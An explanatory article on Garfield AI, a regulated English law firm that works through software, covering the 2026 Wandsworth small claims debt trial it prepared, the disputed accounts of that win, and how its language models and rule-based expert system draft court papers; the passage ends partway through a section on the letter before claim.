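# Garfield AI's pre-trial work in the Taquidir unpaid-fees case (2026)

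## The dispute, the court and the firm

In 2026 Wandsworth County Court, in London, awarded about £7,000 to Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance human resources consultant who had sued a hospitality business over unpaid fees. The court also dismissed the business's counterclaim. Garfield AI, a regulated English law firm that works through software, prepared her case, and a human barrister, Dominic Li, argued it.

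Lawyers in England and Wales are mostly either solicitors, who deal with the client and run the case, or barristers, who specialise in speaking in court. Garfield took the solicitor's place. The firm described the result as the first trial victory anywhere with the support of a regulated AI lawyer, and that claim led the *Financial Times*, the *Guardian* and the *Telegraph* to cover a routine debt case.

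### The course of the dispute

Most of the early dates come from *你的钱，可以讨回来了* (2026), a feature in 中国新闻周刊 (China Newsweek), whose reporter interviewed Taquidir, Li and Garfield's founder, Philip Young. One Essex Court, Li's barristers' chambers, explained in a short notice how the dispute began.

- Some years before the trial: on Taquidir's case, the parties made an oral agreement in a bar in Kensington, west London. They later disputed both its existence and its terms.
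- Before July 2025: the working relationship ended. Taquidir told China Newsweek that the other side refused to pay for her last two months, £5,000 in all.
- July 2025: Taquidir logged in to Garfield for the first time, on the recommendation of a friend who was a lawyer.
- November 2025: she filed her claim with the court.
- Between November 2025 and May 2026: the business instructed solicitors and brought a counterclaim. The Lawyer Portal (2026), a careers site for law students, put the counterclaim at £1,500. Its grounds are not public.
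- 14 May 2026: the court held a three-hour hearing with a barrister on each side, according to Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court*.
- Later in May, or in June 2026: the judge gave a reserved judgment, meaning a decision that comes some time after the hearing instead of at its end.
- 22 June 2026: Garfield announced the win on its website, and the *Financial Times* reported it the same day.

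Some reports give the date of the announcement as the date of the hearing. The Lawyer Portal, for instance, said Li appeared in court on 22 June. That cannot be right, because the judge reserved her decision and Garfield was already announcing the outcome that day. China Newsweek also gave 14 May as the hearing date, and Legal Cheek's *AI law firm wins court case in UK first* and the law firm Foot Anstey's commentary *Garfield AI’s first court victory* placed the hearing in May.

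Sources disagree on the month of the judgment. PYMNTS's *For $500, an AI Beat 2 Lawyers in UK Court*, which relayed the *Financial Times* story, put the ruling in May. The Law Gazette, the solicitors' trade paper, reported in June that the award had come "earlier this month". The judge reserved her decision on 14 May, so she could have delivered it in either month.

Reports also differ on the size of the debt. Most describe £7,000 in unpaid fees, while Taquidir spoke of £5,000. The Lawyer Portal said interest had raised the debt from about £5,000 to about £7,000, an increase of about 40 per cent. None of these reports shows the calculation, so the award may include something else, such as court fees.

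The relationship between the parties is unclear too. Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* describes the defendant as one of Taquidir's clients. China Newsweek reported that Taquidir, who advised hotels and restaurants, worked for about a year under the name of a business owned by someone she knew well. She trusted this person, so nobody wrote the terms down. That business may have been the client Legal Futures mentions. Either way, with no signed contract, the court had to decide what the two parties had said to each other.

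### The small claims track

The county court hears most ordinary civil disputes in England and Wales, and it assigns defended claims to "tracks" by value and complexity. The small claims track is the simplified procedure for most money claims up to £10,000. A district judge, the most junior kind of full-time county court judge, generally hears these cases under the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 27A*. Hearings are informal, and the strict rules of evidence do not apply. The judge may limit cross-examination but must give reasons for the decision. People often represent themselves.

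Before starting court proceedings, the creditor sends a formal demand called a letter before claim. If the debtor still does not pay, the creditor pays a fee and issues a claim. The particulars of claim are the claimant's written statement of the facts and the sum claimed. A debtor who ignores them risks a default judgment, which the court can give without a hearing.

A debtor who wants to contest a claim files a defence, which sets out the parts it disputes and why. The debtor may add a counterclaim, its own claim against the claimant in the same proceedings, which the claimant then has to answer. Lawyers call all these documents the statements of case. PYMNTS attributed the Wandsworth trial to the counterclaim, but a defence alone is enough to send a small claim towards a hearing if the parties do not settle.

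Each side next completes a directions questionnaire, a form that gives the court information for planning the case, such as the number of witnesses. The court then issues directions, instructions on what each side must do and by when. One direction covers disclosure, the duty to give the other side documents relevant to the dispute. In larger cases, disclosure can include documents that damage a party's own position. The standard direction on the small claims track requires each party to send only the documents it intends to rely on, normally 14 days before the hearing.

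Two other documents matter in a case about a conversation. A witness statement is a person's written evidence, which they confirm is true. The trial bundle is the ordered, page-numbered file of documents that the judge and both sides use at the hearing.

Most small claims now also go through mediation, in which a neutral person helps the parties look for a settlement. The change took effect on 22 May 2024. HSF Kramer's *Compulsory mediation commences in County Court small claims* (2024), another law firm's note, described it as the first use of compulsory mediation across an entire part of the civil justice system. Once the parties have filed their questionnaires, the court automatically refers the claim to its own mediation service for a session that the Law Gazette described as free and one hour long. The parties don't have to settle, but if the claim goes on to a hearing, the judge must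 consider whether to penalise a party that did not attend the session. The Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 51ZE* sets this rule and keeps the scheme in force until 6 April 2027.

Taquidir's claim appears to fall within the scheme. Davies (2025), which provides services to insurers, explained in a Q&A for practitioners that from 28 July 2025 legal representatives had to issue claims for a specified sum through the court's online system, and that claims they issued there from that date came within mandatory mediation. Taquidir filed hers about four months later. Published accounts of the case leave out whether a mediation session took place and what either side offered.

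The rule on costs best explains why a firm like Garfield exists. In larger civil cases the loser usually pays much of the winner's legal bill. On the small claims track the winner generally recovers only court fees, a small fixed sum for issuing the claim, and limited expenses such as travel and lost earnings. The judge can order a party who has behaved unreasonably to pay more, but Advicenow, a legal information service for the public, says this happens only very occasionally.

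A creditor who hires a solicitor to recover £5,000 therefore pays the solicitor out of that money. The rule also applied to the defendant business, which hired both a solicitor and a barrister and would not normally have recovered their fees even if it had won completely.

### Garfield.Law Ltd

Garfield AI is a trading name of Garfield.Law Limited. Its founders registered the company as Project Garfield Ltd on 5 May 2023, and it took its present name in January 2025, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for GARFIELD.LAW LIMITED (14848790)*. Its registered office is in Royal Tunbridge Wells, Kent.

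Philip Young, the chief executive, qualified as a solicitor in 1999. He worked at Hill Dickinson and Baker McKenzie before co-founding Cooke, Young & Keidan, a City of London firm specialising in commercial disputes. He retired from the firm in 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which he began to experiment with. Young told the Law Gazette that the jump in ability with GPT-4 in 2023 persuaded him to build something of his own.

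The idea of focusing on small debts came from his brother-in-law, Andy King, a self-employed plumber. King told Legal Futures that he usually had to write off unpaid bills because chasing them through the courts cost too much, and that some customers knew this and used it to get free work.

Young then recruited Daniel Long, a physicist, as co-founder and technical head. The Law Gazette reported that Long was working on a doctorate in quantum physics at the time. China Newsweek reported that he had just finished a master's degree and was about to leave for a doctorate in Australia. Young and Long spent about two years building and testing a system that combines a large language model (AI trained on text to generate text in response to instructions) with an expert system (software that applies fixed rules written by people).

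The service covers unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in England and Wales, and takes a user from the first reminder up to trial. In Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, Young listed sole traders, large companies, law firms and accountancy firms among the early users. He said the service could expand next to small claims over housing disrepair, and thought it might eventually have a role on the fast track, the tier above small claims. He expected people to want human lawyers for bigger cases.

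The £10,000 ceiling matches the limit of the small claims track and results from what the founders chose to build. The firm's licence, as it appears on the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA)'s *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)*, does not cap the value of a claim. The SRA, which authorises and regulates law firms in England and Wales, licensed Garfield as an alternative business structure, a type of law firm that non-lawyers may help to own or manage. The register names Young as head of legal practice.

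The licence permits Garfield to conduct litigation, which means issuing and running court proceedings for someone else. The law reserves that work to authorised people and firms. Anyone may use a general chatbot to draft their own claim, but the chatbot's maker may not run the case for them. Garfield may run a client's case under conditions that include a bar on proposing case law and a requirement that the client approve each step.

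The SRA granted Garfield AI's licence on 14 March 2025, with effect from the same day, according to the register. The public learned of it in May, since the law firm Dechert dates the SRA's news release to 6 May. Other reports give different dates for the authorisation. The Lawyer Portal gave April 2025, as did Greg Lambert, a host of the podcast The Geek in Review, in the episode *Philip Young of Garfield AI* (2025). *First court case win for AI powered law firm*, a note by the large City firm Slaughter and May, gave May. Computer Weekly gave both May and June in a single article.

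Reports also differ on how long approval took. Legal Futures and the Law Gazette both reported eight months at the time. A year later, China Newsweek reported eighteen months. The longer figure may include discussions before the formal application, though the magazine did not explain it. The eight-month figure is more reliable because two publications reported it when the approval was recent.

### The public record

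Nobody has published the judgment, as the Law Gazette noted in its report of the win. The statements of case, witness statements and trial bundle are not public either. Outsiders therefore cannot check what the judge decided about the conversation in Kensington, which witnesses she believed, or whether Garfield's drafting affected the result. Slaughter and May reported no public indication that the defendant intended to appeal, and an appeal is the usual way for a county court case to produce a published judgment.

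The SRA's register and its news release, *SRA approves first AI-driven law firm*, confirm the firm's status and the checks the regulator made before granting it. Companies House records give the company's history, and the court rules set out the procedure. None of these official sources covers the Wandsworth case.

Almost all the evidence about the case comes from the winning side. Young gave his account in Garfield's announcement, in an interview with Legal Futures and in a LinkedIn post that Bar and Bench's *In a first, AI law firm helps HR consultant win trial* quoted at length. Li spoke to reporters, and his chambers published a notice. Taquidir described her experience in the announcement and to China Newsweek. All of them had first-hand knowledge and reason to be pleased with the outcome.

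The press reports add less support than their number might suggest. Legal Futures, the Law Gazette and PYMNTS all carry Young's remark that AI "did not replace the judge, the barrister or the legal system", along with much of the same surrounding detail. These reports are better evidence of what Garfield announced than of what happened in court. China Newsweek did more reporting of its own, but its three witnesses to the case were the claimant, her barrister and her law firm's founder. It asked the SRA several times to comment on the case and received no substantive reply. None of these publications names the defendant or includes a comment from its lawyers.

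## Three accounts of what won the case

The judgment has not been published, and people have explained Taquidir's win in three ways. Garfield presents it as a victory for an AI lawyer over human lawyers. Sceptics, most of them anonymous, reply that a highly qualified barrister won an ordinary case and the software only drafted routine papers. Commentators at other law firms credit software and people together, and are more interested in which debts people can now afford to pursue.

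### Garfield's account

In a LinkedIn post that Bar and Bench quoted, Young called the case the "first trial ever won by an AI lawyer against human opposition". He also argued that it was harder than an ordinary small claim, which might take an hour and end with the judge deciding on the spot. This one took three hours, with numerous witnesses, extensive cross-examination and a reserved judgment.

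The opposition matters to this argument because the defendant was paying lawyers to find fault with Taquidir's case. Young told Legal Futures that the judge "must have been aware" of Garfield, whose name was "all over the court papers", but made no comment on it. He took her silence as "a true compliment". It is weak evidence of quality, because a judge deciding what two people agreed in a bar has little reason to remark on who drafted the papers unless the drafting is bad enough to cause trouble.

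Some of the press went further than Young. Owens (2026) wrote in the Canadian Lawyer magazine article *A British AI law firm just won a court case* that Garfield had "outworked a conventionally staffed legal team in open court". Owens saw the case as the profession's first proof that AI could replace a lawyer's preparatory work, whereas earlier tools had only assisted with it. That reading relies on the statement, common in press reports, that no human lawyer took part in the preparation.

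Young of Garfield also told Legal Futures, "Without Garfield, this case would not have existed." He said Taquidir could not afford lawyers, so the software created work for the defendant's solicitors and barrister, and for Li, instead of taking work away from anyone.

Taquidir's account supports him. She told China Newsweek that her lawyer friend had warned her the usual route was expensive, and that she did not want to spend a large sum before knowing whether she would get her money back. She also said she never felt embarrassed to ask the software the same thing twice.

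However, Young was comparing Garfield with a solicitor, and Taquidir could also have filed the claim herself, perhaps with help from a general chatbot. Nobody can know whether she would have, but her testimony is the best evidence available, and it favours Garfield on this point.

Young's formal statement was much more modest than his LinkedIn post. He said that AI had made the process cheaper and easier, which allowed someone with a good claim to get a hearing, but that it had not replaced the judge or the barrister. He described the case to Legal Futures as a collaboration in which the software took the case "right the way up to the front door of the court" and the barrister then took over. His co-founder, Daniel Long, told Computer Weekly that the case was "not about gimmicks or replacing lawyers". According to the Law Gazette, the firm attributed the result to a combination of AI support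 and skilled human advocacy.

In this account, Garfield claims only to have brought a good case before a judge. That is easier to defend than the claim that an AI lawyer won a trial, and most of the sceptics' objections do not apply to it.

### The sceptics' account

The sharpest criticism appeared in anonymous reader comments under the Legal Cheek report. The commenters may have known nothing about the case beyond the news, so their comments are useful as arguments but not as evidence. A reader called "AI Sceptic" wrote that the article really meant "an AI drafted some documents and a barrister won the case". Another asked whether a barrister had simply won a straightforward debt claim.

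A commenter called "Frances" argued at more length that Taquidir won because Garfield sent a barrister from a top set of chambers, with a distinction in the BCL (Oxford's postgraduate law degree), to a small county court claim. Frances wrote that a person did all the cross-examination and oral argument and prepared the skeleton argument, a written outline of a party's case for the judge. Frances also doubted that other claimants could count on the same help, reasoning that either Garfield had paid the barrister itself or he had worked for very little.

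The lack of a signed contract gives this account some support. The judge probably had to decide which witnesses to believe, and cross-examination is the main way a barrister can influence that decision.

But the defendant had a barrister too, so having one cannot by itself explain why Taquidir won. The sceptics would need to show that Li was the better advocate, and none of the reports names the opposing barrister. Owens, who wanted to show how little human help Garfield had needed, called Li "a recently called junior advocate", while Frances called him highly qualified. Both descriptions can be true, since he qualified in 2024, according to China Newsweek, and belongs to a leading commercial chambers.

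Taquidir may have won simply because the business owed her the money and the judge believed her, in which case neither the software nor the barrister deserves most of the credit.

Other sceptics question whether the software did anything new. Anonymous posters have argued that general chatbots such as ChatGPT could already draft papers like these, and that the case made the news only because Garfield is a law firm. One Legal Cheek commenter, from a small technology company, said ChatGPT had helped the company wear down a rival that accused it of copyright infringement. Another claimed to have spent nothing on solicitors in a dispute that had cost the opposing company £60,000. The first commenter's rival gave up, and the second commenter reported no result, so neither story shows a chatbot user winning at trial.

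Two reviewers of Young and Long's government grant application also disagreed about whether Garfield's technology was novel. Young and Long told China Newsweek that one called it undoubtedly revolutionary, while the other saw nothing unique, revolutionary or novel in it.

The usual reply to the chatbot objection is about safety and responsibility. China Newsweek reported that the SRA wanted a regulated alternative because more people were taking legal problems to tools like ChatGPT. A wrong answer can damage a litigant's case and, in some circumstances, could put them in contempt of court. These risks are a good reason to prefer a regulated service, but they do not show that Garfield drafts better than a general chatbot. That would require comparing the two on the same case, which none of the published accounts does.

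### The law-firm commentators' account

Foot Anstey disputed the headlines, writing in its commentary, "This was not autonomous litigation." It said Garfield appeared to have helped mainly with the procedural and document-heavy stages, while a barrister handled the advocacy. The firm also cited a 2025 warning from Dame Victoria Sharp, a senior High Court judge, about lawyers who rely on AI-generated authorities and quotations without checking them. It concluded that lawyers remain accountable for everything they put before a court, whatever tools they use.

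The Solicitors Regulation Authority took the same position when it licensed Garfield. Named solicitors are responsible for all the system's outputs and for anything that goes wrong. A client therefore knows who is answerable for a mistake, but the rule is not evidence of how carefully anyone read the papers in Taquidir's case.

Commentators also use the word "autonomous" in different ways. The SRA said Garfield was not autonomous because it takes a step only with the client's approval. Wooff (2026), in *A Spotter's Guide to the AI Law Firm*, classed Garfield as a "full AI law firm", a type in which the software generates routine work autonomously and qualified lawyers oversee the results. The two descriptions are compatible because software can write a letter without human help and still need permission to send it.

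Foot Anstey thought the most important question might be "which claims become economically viable" rather than who does the work. If software made small debts cheaper to recover, the firm expected more claims, more demands before proceedings, more use of the county court for small sums and more pressure on debtors. It did not say whether this would improve access to justice or simply give the courts more to do. It also warned that people using unregulated tools might file defective applications and inaccurate documents, which would add to judges' work.

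Wicks (2026), in *AI has officially won an English court case*, a post on a legal careers site, wrote that the phrase "AI lawyer" "doesn't tell the whole story", because no AI addressed the judge. Wicks thought the more disruptive change was that software had done preparation that normally takes up much of a solicitor's time, and that too much attention to the advocacy would hide this. Mark Lewis, a lawyer at the firm Stephenson Harwood, told Computer Weekly that the win validated Garfield's platform for small claims, where legal costs keep people out of court. He reserved judgment on how far AI would displace lawyers in more complex trials.

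This account fits the undisputed facts best, partly because it makes the smallest claim about what decided the trial. Its weak point is the forecast that legal claims in general will rise, because one successful case shows only that one freelancer found a way to sue. The commentators also worked from public reports, and Foot Anstey cited Garfield's own announcement. Law firms that sell litigation services have a commercial reason to stress the value of human judgment, just as Garfield has one to stress the value of its software.

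### The claim to be a world first

Garfield's announcement, as Foot Anstey quoted it, claimed only that nobody had won a trial "with the support of a regulated AI lawyer" before. Young's LinkedIn post made a broader claim by leaving out both "regulated" and "with the support of". Slaughter and May reported an even broader claim by Young, that no AI-powered law firm had ever won a case in any court. The Law Gazette mentioned that "some killjoys" had questioned the claim, but did not name them or give their reasons. Whether the claim holds depends on the meanings of "regulated", "contested", "trial" and "AI lawyer".

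The word "regulated" greatly limits which firms the claim covers. The SRA called Garfield the first purely AI-based firm it had authorised, and Owens reported in June 2026 that it was still the only one in England and Wales. If so, the first trial win there by a regulated firm of this kind had to be Garfield's. The worldwide claim is harder to establish because it assumes that no similar firm licensed elsewhere had already won a trial, and none of the reports describes a search for such a firm.

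The defendant contested the case, hiring solicitors and a barrister and bringing a counterclaim. Li, who was in the room, called the case "hard-fought".

The word "trial" matters because Garfield's clients had apparently won judgments before. Boussias Events' speaker biography *Philip Young* lists Garfield as the first regulated AI tool to start court proceedings and obtain judgments, and mentions the Wandsworth trial as a later achievement. The earlier judgments may have been default judgments, won without opposition. If they count as victories, the version Slaughter and May reported is too broad. The May 2026 hearing was different because both sides gave evidence and a judge decided between them. Small claims hearings are informal, but one with several witnesses, cross-examination and a reserved judgment can reasonably be called a trial.

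"AI lawyer" is the hardest term to defend. After the win, the Law Gazette's humorous Obiter column tried its regular "Lawyer in the news" questionnaire on the chatbot on Garfield's website. To the first question, "Why become a lawyer?", the chatbot replied in part, "I am not a lawyer". It said it was an AI legal assistant that could not give legal advice, and recommended instructing a solicitor. It answered questions about the case and about career highs and lows only with a stock message that it did not know. Garfield's support staff later contacted the paper politely, and the column reported that its account was no longer active.

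The column was a joke, and the chatbot may be separate from the software that drafts court papers, so the exchange is not evidence of the quality of Taquidir's documents. But the chatbot's answer contradicted the title that the firm's publicity gave the product. The SRA's phrase, "AI-powered litigation assistant", is more accurate because the company holds the licence, named solicitors answer for its work, and a barrister spoke in court.

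People who prepared their own cases with unregulated tools such as ChatGPT may also have won earlier trials. Such a win would not contradict Garfield's announcement, because ChatGPT is not a regulated law firm. It could contradict the LinkedIn post, because ChatGPT can be called an AI lawyer about as reasonably as Garfield's software can. These wins would be hard to trace, since people who represent themselves may never mention which software they used, and small claims judgments seldom become public. The narrow claim about a regulated firm and a contested trial is therefore plausible, but the claim to the first such win by any AI "anywhere, ever" remains unproven.

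### Four questions that divide the accounts

All three camps accept that software prepared papers, that Li argued the case and that Taquidir won. They disagree about how much the software and Li each contributed to the win. The answer depends on four questions of fact.

- What did the software produce? Garfield deserves more credit if it turned Taquidir's messages and recollections into persuasive evidence than if it filled in standard forms.
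- Who checked the papers? If Young corrected them heavily, Garfield worked much like a small conventional firm with good software. If he barely looked at them, the professional accountability that the commentators emphasise did little to protect the client in practice.
- What did the advocacy add? The sceptics' account needs Li's work at the hearing to have changed the result. Garfield's needs the papers to have given him a case he could win, and Li has spoken well of them.
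- What did the claim cost, and who paid? The argument that small debts are now worth pursuing depends on the full price, including the court's fees and the barrister's, and not only on what Taquidir paid Garfield.

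## How Garfield turns a client's papers into court documents

Garfield's software uses language models to extract facts from the client's documents and messages, and an expert system that applies fixed rules to determine what can happen next in a debt claim. Nearly all public descriptions of how this works come from the founders, Philip Young and Daniel Long, and most date from 2025.

The most detailed account is the American Arbitration Association's *Garfield Law*, a podcast interview from August 2025. The founders also talked to each other in *Daniel Long*, an episode of Young's podcast, Litigating AI. The episode came out on 8 January 2026, but the conversation took place in November 2025, the week Google launched its Gemini 3 model. Taquidir first logged in to Garfield in July 2025 and had her hearing in May 2026, so the software may have changed during her case.

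### Why fixed rules control the language models

A language model is probabilistic, so the same request can produce different answers, some of them false. Young told the American Arbitration Association that he and Long limited what the language models could do by putting them under the control of an expert system, which is deterministic and always produces the same result from the same facts. This reduces the risk of hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact.

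Under this design, no language model decides whether a claim is valid. For example, a model might extract the due date from an invoice, and ordinary program code would then work out whether the time limit for suing has passed. If the model misreads the date, the code will reach the wrong result, but the error is in a single fact that the client can see and correct.

Long also said on Litigating AI that some jobs have to work every time, and that AI is unlikely to be right 100 per cent of the time. The expert system therefore keeps track of waiting periods, offers the client the right options at each stage, generates the documents and sends them out. Maintaining it takes up most of his team's time.

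Young asked Long whether better models might one day do this work reliably. Long saw little benefit in that. He thought it would save programmers from writing the rules down, but running those rules through a model would be less efficient.

The founders believe small debt claims suit this design because each one is a "closed problem space", Long's term for a process with many possible paths that all come to an end. In Litigating AI's *Introducing Garfield AI*, Young described the process as a series of steps with fairly well-defined inputs and outputs. Once the court has issued a claim, for instance, the debtor can pay, admit the debt, defend the claim or ignore it, and each response has a known next step. Young told The Geek in Review that only about 2 to 5 per cent of cases are defended.

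Long's first version of the program was a single block of "if this, then that" instructions, which quickly became hard to manage. He replaced it with a separate module for each stage, which defines the actions available at that stage. The team can add a stage without rewriting the rest. Young thought the approach would fail on much larger disputes, because complexity rises faster than value as cases gain parties and issues.

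Rules can determine when a witness statement is due, but even a small claim also raises questions that rules cannot settle, such as what two people agreed in a bar. Taquidir's case depended on a question of this kind, so the expert system could manage the procedure but not resolve the central dispute.

### From invoice to finished letter

A new client first has to pass the identity and money-laundering checks that law firms must carry out. The client then explains the debt and uploads the invoices and any written contract. A client with no written contract, like Taquidir, has to supply the terms from memory. Long said most people type to Garfield casually, though it can also handle messages written like formal letters.

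Many language models then work on this material in parallel. Long told the American Arbitration Association that they determine how the client's instructions should change different parts of the claim. They also extract details such as contract dates, amounts and the separate items on a bill. He did not describe comparing several models' answers about the same fact, so the parallel design probably narrows each model's task but does not check its answers.

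Garfield then shows the client what it has extracted. Long gave the example of a message that the software had found a company number on an invoice and recorded it as the client's because it looked like theirs. The client can correct any mistakes before continuing.

The expert system also tests whether the claim belongs on the platform. According to Young's podcast interviews, Garfield will not take on:

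- claims above £10,000;
- claims brought too late, which usually means more than six years after the debt fell due, or twelve if the parties made the contract by deed, a more formal kind of document;
- claims under a contract with an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private decision-maker instead of a court;
- claims that are not for small debts, which some early users tried to bring anyway.

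Garfield also works out what interest the client can ask for. If the claim passes, the client chooses between a polite reminder and a letter before claim. Court guidance sets out what a letter before claim must cover, including the amount, what it is for, when it was due and any interest.

Garfield drafts the letter and shows it to the client, who approves it and pays. Young also reviewed documents before they went out, at least in the period the founders described. The expert system then sends the letter by email or post, or clients can download it and send it themselves. Garfield drafts the claim form and particulars of claim in the same way, and sends them to the court after the client has approved them and paid.

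The founders have not said exactly how much of each document a language model writes and how much comes from a template. Young told The Geek in Review that many small claims documents are template-driven or vary only within narrow limits. The law firm Teacher Stern wrote in *Garfield.law & the 'Robot Solicitor' Sensation* that the software "simply fills out forms based on user input". That may be close to the truth for a claim form, but the software also has to find the relevant facts in a contract or a rambling message, which older form-filling software could not do well.

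The approval step gives the client control over the case and much of the responsibility for accuracy. Young told the Law Gazette that the client supplies the facts and the firm supplies the process. Long said that he and Young did not want users to "take their hands off the wheel".

One of Young's favourite success stories, which he told Litigating AI, is about a user who recovered about £7,000 after spending a total of four minutes on Garfield. That time had to cover entering the debt, checking what the software had extracted and approving the letter. The story is good evidence of Garfield's speed, but it also suggests that some clients check very little, and a client's approval does not show that anyone has read the draft.

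### The links to the court, the companies register and the client's accounts

Garfield exchanges data with the county court through an application programming interface (API), which lets programs send data directly to each other. Young told The Geek in Review that the firm was connected to the court's bulk issuing centre in Northampton. Young probably meant the Civil Bulk Upload Service, but did not name it.

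The government's guide, *Make multiple claims using the Civil National Business Centre* (2014), describes the Northampton service under an older name. Officials designed the service for councils, banks, and credit card and utility companies that make ten or more claims a day. A freelancer with one unpaid invoice can apparently use it through Garfield.

The court's computers run their own checks on these claims. According to the service's technical manual, *CNBC Customer Interface Definition* (de Chastelain, Forde and colleagues, 2025), the system first checks the sender's security certificate and the data format, then the individual entries. For example, the defendant's postcode must be in England or Wales, and the claim must include a signed statement of truth, the formal confirmation that its contents are true. The system stops at the first error and rejects the claim with an explanation.

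The manual also limits the particulars of claim to 24 lines of 45 characters, or 1,080 characters, and a standard paragraph claiming interest uses six of those lines. The remaining 18 are enough for an unpaid invoice but leave very little room to describe a disputed conversation. A claimant who needs more space can send separate particulars within 14 days of the defendant receiving the claim form.

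These checks test whether a claim is complete, but the court's system can do little to test whether it is true, because it usually has nothing to compare with the claim. Under the Ministry of Justice's rules for the centre, sending the data counts as filing the document, and claimants do not have to attach their contract documents unless they serve separate particulars. Under the same rules, a case moves to another court when the defendant files a counterclaim. If Taquidir's claim began in Northampton, the business's counterclaim would have moved it out of the bulk centre.

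When the debtor is a company, Garfield also looks up its status and latest accounts at Companies House, the official register of companies, and tells the client whether it appears solvent. This can save the client from paying to sue a business that has no money.

A third link imports unpaid invoices from the client's accounting software. According to *Garfield*, a July 2026 listing in the app store of the accounting company Xero, Garfield reads invoice amounts, due dates, outstanding balances and the debtor's contact details. Accounting software keeps this information in labelled fields, so a language model should not have to find it on a scanned page. That removes one source of error, though any mistakes in the client's bookkeeping will be imported too.

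### An invented example: the wrong company number

Suppose a design studio, Alder Ltd, sends a £2,400 invoice to a café company, Birch Ltd. The invoice shows both companies' registration numbers. A language model swaps the two numbers but records the names, addresses and amount correctly. The founders have not explained every detail of how their checks work, so parts of this example are inference.

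1. Garfield shows Alder's owner the number it has recorded for her company. She can correct it in seconds if she recognises the mistake. This is the check most likely to work, because few people are better placed to spot it, but an owner in a hurry could easily miss a wrong eight-digit number.
2. The expert system checks the amount and the date. The debt is under £10,000 and recent, so the claim passes. A rule that compared each company's name with its number would catch the error, but neither founder mentioned one.
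3. Garfield looks up the debtor at Companies House. If it searches by number, it will find Alder instead of Birch, and comparing the names would expose the mistake. Without that comparison, the owner could receive a reassuring report on the finances of her own company. If Garfield searches by name, it will find the right company despite the error.
4. The owner reads the draft letter. If the letter includes the company numbers, she has another chance to notice, as does any solicitor who reviews it.
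5. Garfield sends the claim to the court. The claim data that de Chastelain and colleagues list include the defendant's name and address but no company number, so the court's automatic checks would not find the error.

The mistake might do no harm in court, because the claim would still name the right defendant at the right address. The more serious risk is at the third step, where the owner might decide to sue an insolvent café because her own company's accounts look healthy. If a claim already served on the defendant contains an error, HMCTS's *Claim form N1SDT (MCOL secure data transfer)* lets a claimant who used the court's upload system amend the claim or serve it again.

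### Errors that begin with the client

Garfield's checks are best at finding mistakes the software makes, such as a misread date or an amount copied from the wrong line, because the client has the correct information and can compare it with the draft. The client's approval offers much less protection against the client's own mistakes.

Alder's owner might misremember a price agreed over the phone as £2,400 when it was £2,000. If her invoice also says £2,400, Garfield will extract that figure correctly, she will confirm it, and each later document will contain it. Nothing at Companies House or in the court's system would reveal the error.

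An omitted fact is just as hard to find. For example, the café may have complained about the designs, and the claimant may leave this out because she thinks the complaint was unfair. A good solicitor would probably ask whether the customer had ever objected to the work. Garfield could ask this too if its developers had included the question, but neither could make her answer fully. The complaint might not come up again until the café filed its defence.

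Taquidir's claim was especially vulnerable to this kind of error because it rested on a disputed oral agreement. The software could help her describe the conversation clearly and consistently, but it had no independent record of what anyone had said. The court would have to test her memory against the other side's at the hearing.

### The ban on proposing case law

The Solicitors Regulation Authority said Garfield would not be able to propose case law, which it described as a high-risk area for language models. This restriction is meant to prevent invented court cases, but the regulator did not explain how the software enforces it.

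Recent cases show why the regulator was worried. Slaughter and May reported that the law firm Pinsent Masons misled the High Court in *Cork v Smith* (2026) after relying on search results from an AI system, and that Pinsent Masons then referred itself to the regulator. In *Munir*, an immigration tribunal told lawyers to check AI-produced work rigorously after incorrect citations appeared in two cases.

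The ban has little effect on Garfield's present work, since Young described small debt claims as heavy on facts and legally simple. It would matter much more in a dispute that depended on earlier judgments. The ban also doesn't prevent other hallucinations, such as an invented payment date or a misstated contract term. Garfield relies on the client's check and the solicitor's review to catch those.

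### Testing with simulated clients

Long told the American Arbitration Association that his team spent perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of its time building Garfield and most of it testing the system. Some of the testing was the ordinary software kind, in which programmers enter known information and check that they get the expected result.

The team also had a language model play a client, who might have a small debt to recover or some other problem. They checked whether Garfield classified the case correctly and where it ran into difficulty. The team could run many of these conversations at once, which made it practical to test a process with so many branches. The firm also uses language models to analyse what real users do, to find where something went wrong and what the user had wanted to happen.

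Simulated clients are a sensible way to find dead ends in a procedure, but they are less useful for finding the problems that real clients create, because a simulated client is unlikely to forget a phone call or hide an embarrassing email unless someone designs it to. Classifying a claim correctly is also a much easier test than drafting particulars that will withstand a hostile barrister's challenges.

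In these interviews the founders gave no error rate for the extraction of facts or for the finished documents. Young said the regulator considered a product good enough if it worked at least as well as a reasonably competent human. A fair test of that standard would be to give Garfield and several solicitors the same client papers, then have assessors count the wrong and missing facts in each draft without knowing who wrote it.

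In the wider justice system too, the Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) found that AI use was growing considerably faster than independent evidence of its effects on the public. This included informal use by judges, lawyers and people representing themselves, as well as official projects. Without independent measurements, nobody outside the firm can say how many errors Garfield's safeguards prevent.

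### Changes since 2025

According to the July 2026 Xero listing, users can now select many overdue invoices and create claims in bulk, and a company can give its finance, legal and operations staff different levels of access. The listing describes no changes to the language models or to the checks on their work. Young told the Law Gazette in 2025 that the system used an "enterprise grade" model, but the paper did not name it.

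The range of claims Garfield handles seems to have grown more slowly than Young expected. In a mid-2025 Legal Futures interview, *Lawyers using AI law firm to recover their debts*, he said Garfield would expand within months to loan debts and debts between landlords and tenants. The Xero listing mentions only unpaid invoices of up to £10,000, although a listing in an accounting app store may not cover everything the firm does.

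Young also told Legal Futures that Garfield had issued its first claim forms at the end of the previous month. The software had therefore been handling court proceedings for only a few months when Taquidir filed her claim that November.

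## The letters and statements of case

Young gave Legal Futures the fullest list of what Garfield wrote for Taquidir. Apart from the evidence for the hearing, it consists of a letter before claim, the particulars of claim, an analysis of the counterclaim and a response to it, and the directions questionnaire. None of these documents is public, but the court rules set out what most of them had to contain. Some needed little more than accurate form-filling, but the particulars and the response to the counterclaim needed much more because the two sides disagreed about whether they had a contract.

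### The letter before claim

Under the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction* on pre-action conduct, a creditor should write to the debtor setting out the basis of the claim, a summary of the facts, what she wants and how she calculated any sum. The debtor should reply within 14 days in a straightforward case, or within three months in a very complex one. The reply should identify the facts in dispute, give reasons and include details of any counterclaim.

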